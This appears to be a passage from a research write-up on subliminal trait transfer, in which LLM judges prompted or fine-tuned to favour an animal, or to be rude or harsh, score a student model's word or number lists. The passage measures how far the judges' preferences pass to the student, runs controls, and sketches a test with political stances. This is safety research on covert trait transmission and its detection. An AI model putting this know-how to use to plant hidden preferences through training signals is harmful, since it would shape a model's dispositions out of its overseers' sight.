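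**Transfer** is the accumulated change over 80 training steps. S reached 0.082, which means the ratio of "sloth" to "lemur" differed by about 18 percent between the two students. Of the 16 pairs of runs, 14 moved in the expected direction. The absorption of 0.06 did little to predict such a large shift because it describes only the first step, and the student's lists and their effects on its preferences change as training continues.

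To confirm where the difference came from, the researchers gave both students the average of the two judges' scores. Over eight pairs of runs, S fell from 0.073 to −0.034, which is not statistically different from zero. In another sloth–lemur experiment, which used number lists and judges whose animal was set by a prompt, S fell from 0.089 to 0.004. Both times, the students still moved about as far from their starting point as they had without averaging.

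Removing the reward difference removed the transfer, but this result was almost guaranteed because the two students then had identical rewards. Doubling the difference between the judges is a more demanding test. S then rose to 0.118 in the first experiment and fell to 0.045 in the second, but neither change was statistically clear.

**Behaviour** is the effect on the answers the student writes. The share of sampled answers that chose the sloth differed by only about 0.3 percentage points between the two students. A student can become more likely to complete a fixed sentence with "sloth" without becoming more likely to begin an answer with "Sloth". Kim and Choi found that, within one student, some forms of an animal's name could become more likely while others became less likely.

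### A preference or only a word

A judge can also pass on a preference for an animal that it doesn't favour. When the researchers changed the prompt from "You love" an animal to "You hate" it, the judge's scores kept much the same pattern. Transfer occurred in five of six experiments with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral statement that the judge had read about the animal. In the three "hate" cases, the student moved towards the animal its judge had been told it hated.

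The researchers then wrote prompts that named both animals and changed only which one the judge liked. This reduced emission to a fifth or less of its previous size, and students trained with these judges showed no clear transfer. Judges fine-tuned on comparisons that named both animals equally often also did not pass on their preference, although they expressed it when tested.

So a student's shift towards sloths is weak evidence that its judge preferred sloths. The same problem could affect attempts to trace a student's political views to its judge. If a judge's instructions mention immigration repeatedly, the word itself might influence its scores on unrelated text, whichever side of the issue the judge favours.

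### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi also had Qwen judges score Llama's lists and Llama judges score Qwen's, and they detected no transfer in any of the 46 experiments. The judges' animals still affected their scores, but on different lists from those that would have influenced the student. The average S was 0.002 (95 percent confidence interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for judges built on the student's own model, so any effect across model families was probably less than a third of the same-model effect.

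Belonging to the same family wasn't enough for transfer either. When the researchers replaced the judges in eight experiments that had shown transfer with 8-billion-parameter models from either family, they could no longer detect it. This suggests that the risk is greatest when the judge is a copy of the policy's starting model. Olmo 3, whose judge was a Qwen model, should be at lower risk.

All the judges favoured lists containing letters from their animal's name, and a shared cue like this could still carry a little of the signal between model families. Option numbers may have done the same when Liu and colleagues trained OLMo and Qwen students on Llama's answers.

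### Rude and harsh judges

To test traits that matter more for safety, Kim and Choi used judges prompted to believe that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. They paired these with judges prompted to believe that they loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi ran 12 experiments, each with 40 pairs of runs.

By the end of training, students' descriptions of their own manner had shifted in six of the experiments, toward the judge in four and away from it in two. When the researchers used the students' probabilities to work out which of two self-descriptions they would choose, the net shift was at most about 1 percentage point. In one experiment, the two judges' students chose differently on up to 4 percent of the items, but some of these differences cancelled out. The researchers didn't test whether the students became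 ruder or harsher to users, so their claim that undesirable dispositions reach the student's answers applies only to the student's answers about itself.

One proposal is to measure emission and absorption before training to identify risky judges. The three experiments with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, and the other nine initially moved in the direction that absorption predicted. But in the animal experiments, a rule based on absorption was right only 57 percent of the time about whether an experiment would show transfer. Always predicting no transfer would have been right 61 percent of the time.

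### What a judge swap cancels

Most of these judges' effect on their students was unrelated to the judges' favourite animals. The table shows three of the experiments with Llama, each averaged over eight pairs of runs. A positive change means the student moved towards the first animal in the pair.

| Experiment | Change with the first animal's judge | Change with the second animal's judge | Shared change | S |
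|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloth–lemur, invented words, fine-tuned judges | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Sloth–lemur, numbers, prompted judges | −0.59 | −0.77 | −0.68 | +0.09 |
| Elephant–tiger, numbers, prompted judges | +0.79 | +0.88 | +0.83 | −0.04 |

In the elephant–tiger experiment, training with the elephant judge more than doubled the odds of "elephant" over "tiger", but training with the tiger judge raised the same odds slightly more. A researcher who tested only the elephant judge's student before and after training might therefore wrongly conclude that it had learned the judge's preference. With number lists, the sloth judge's student moved away from sloths, which counts as transfer only because the lemur judge's student moved even further away.

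Comparing the two judges avoids attributing their shared effect to an animal, but it also cancels that effect. In the elephant–tiger experiment, both judges caused a shift of about 0.8, but a judge swap would show only the difference between the students, which was less than 0.1. Across the whole study, the animal-specific part was only 0.4 to 4 percent of the judges' total effect, so the comparison cancels at least 96 percent of the total. This range won't apply to every judge swap, because the judges here were copies of one model with different favourite animals, and judges from different companies probably have less in common.

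The shared part came largely from how the judges scored. Because each judge was a copy of the student's starting model, it gave high scores to lists that were already likely under the student, whichever animal the judge favoured. Training therefore taught the student to follow the required format and write more typical lists, which also changed the probabilities of animal names.

Random scores are an imperfect control for this shared effect. When Kim and Choi shuffled the scores within each group of lists, the student barely changed, with a KL divergence from its starting point of 0.001, compared with 1.13 in normal training. A comparison with that student would therefore mix the judge's preferences with the general effects of training. A third student, trained with a copy of the judge that has no favourite animal, would help to separate them. Comparing it with the starting model would show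 the effect of scoring without the added trait, and comparing it with the other two students would show what each animal adds.

None of these studies tested whether political stances also pass through a judge's scores, but the same design could. A researcher could train students on number lists scored by judges prompted to favour immigration, oppose it or take no side, then measure the students' log-odds on immigration questions. All three prompts would need to mention immigration equally often, so that the word alone could not cause a difference between the students.
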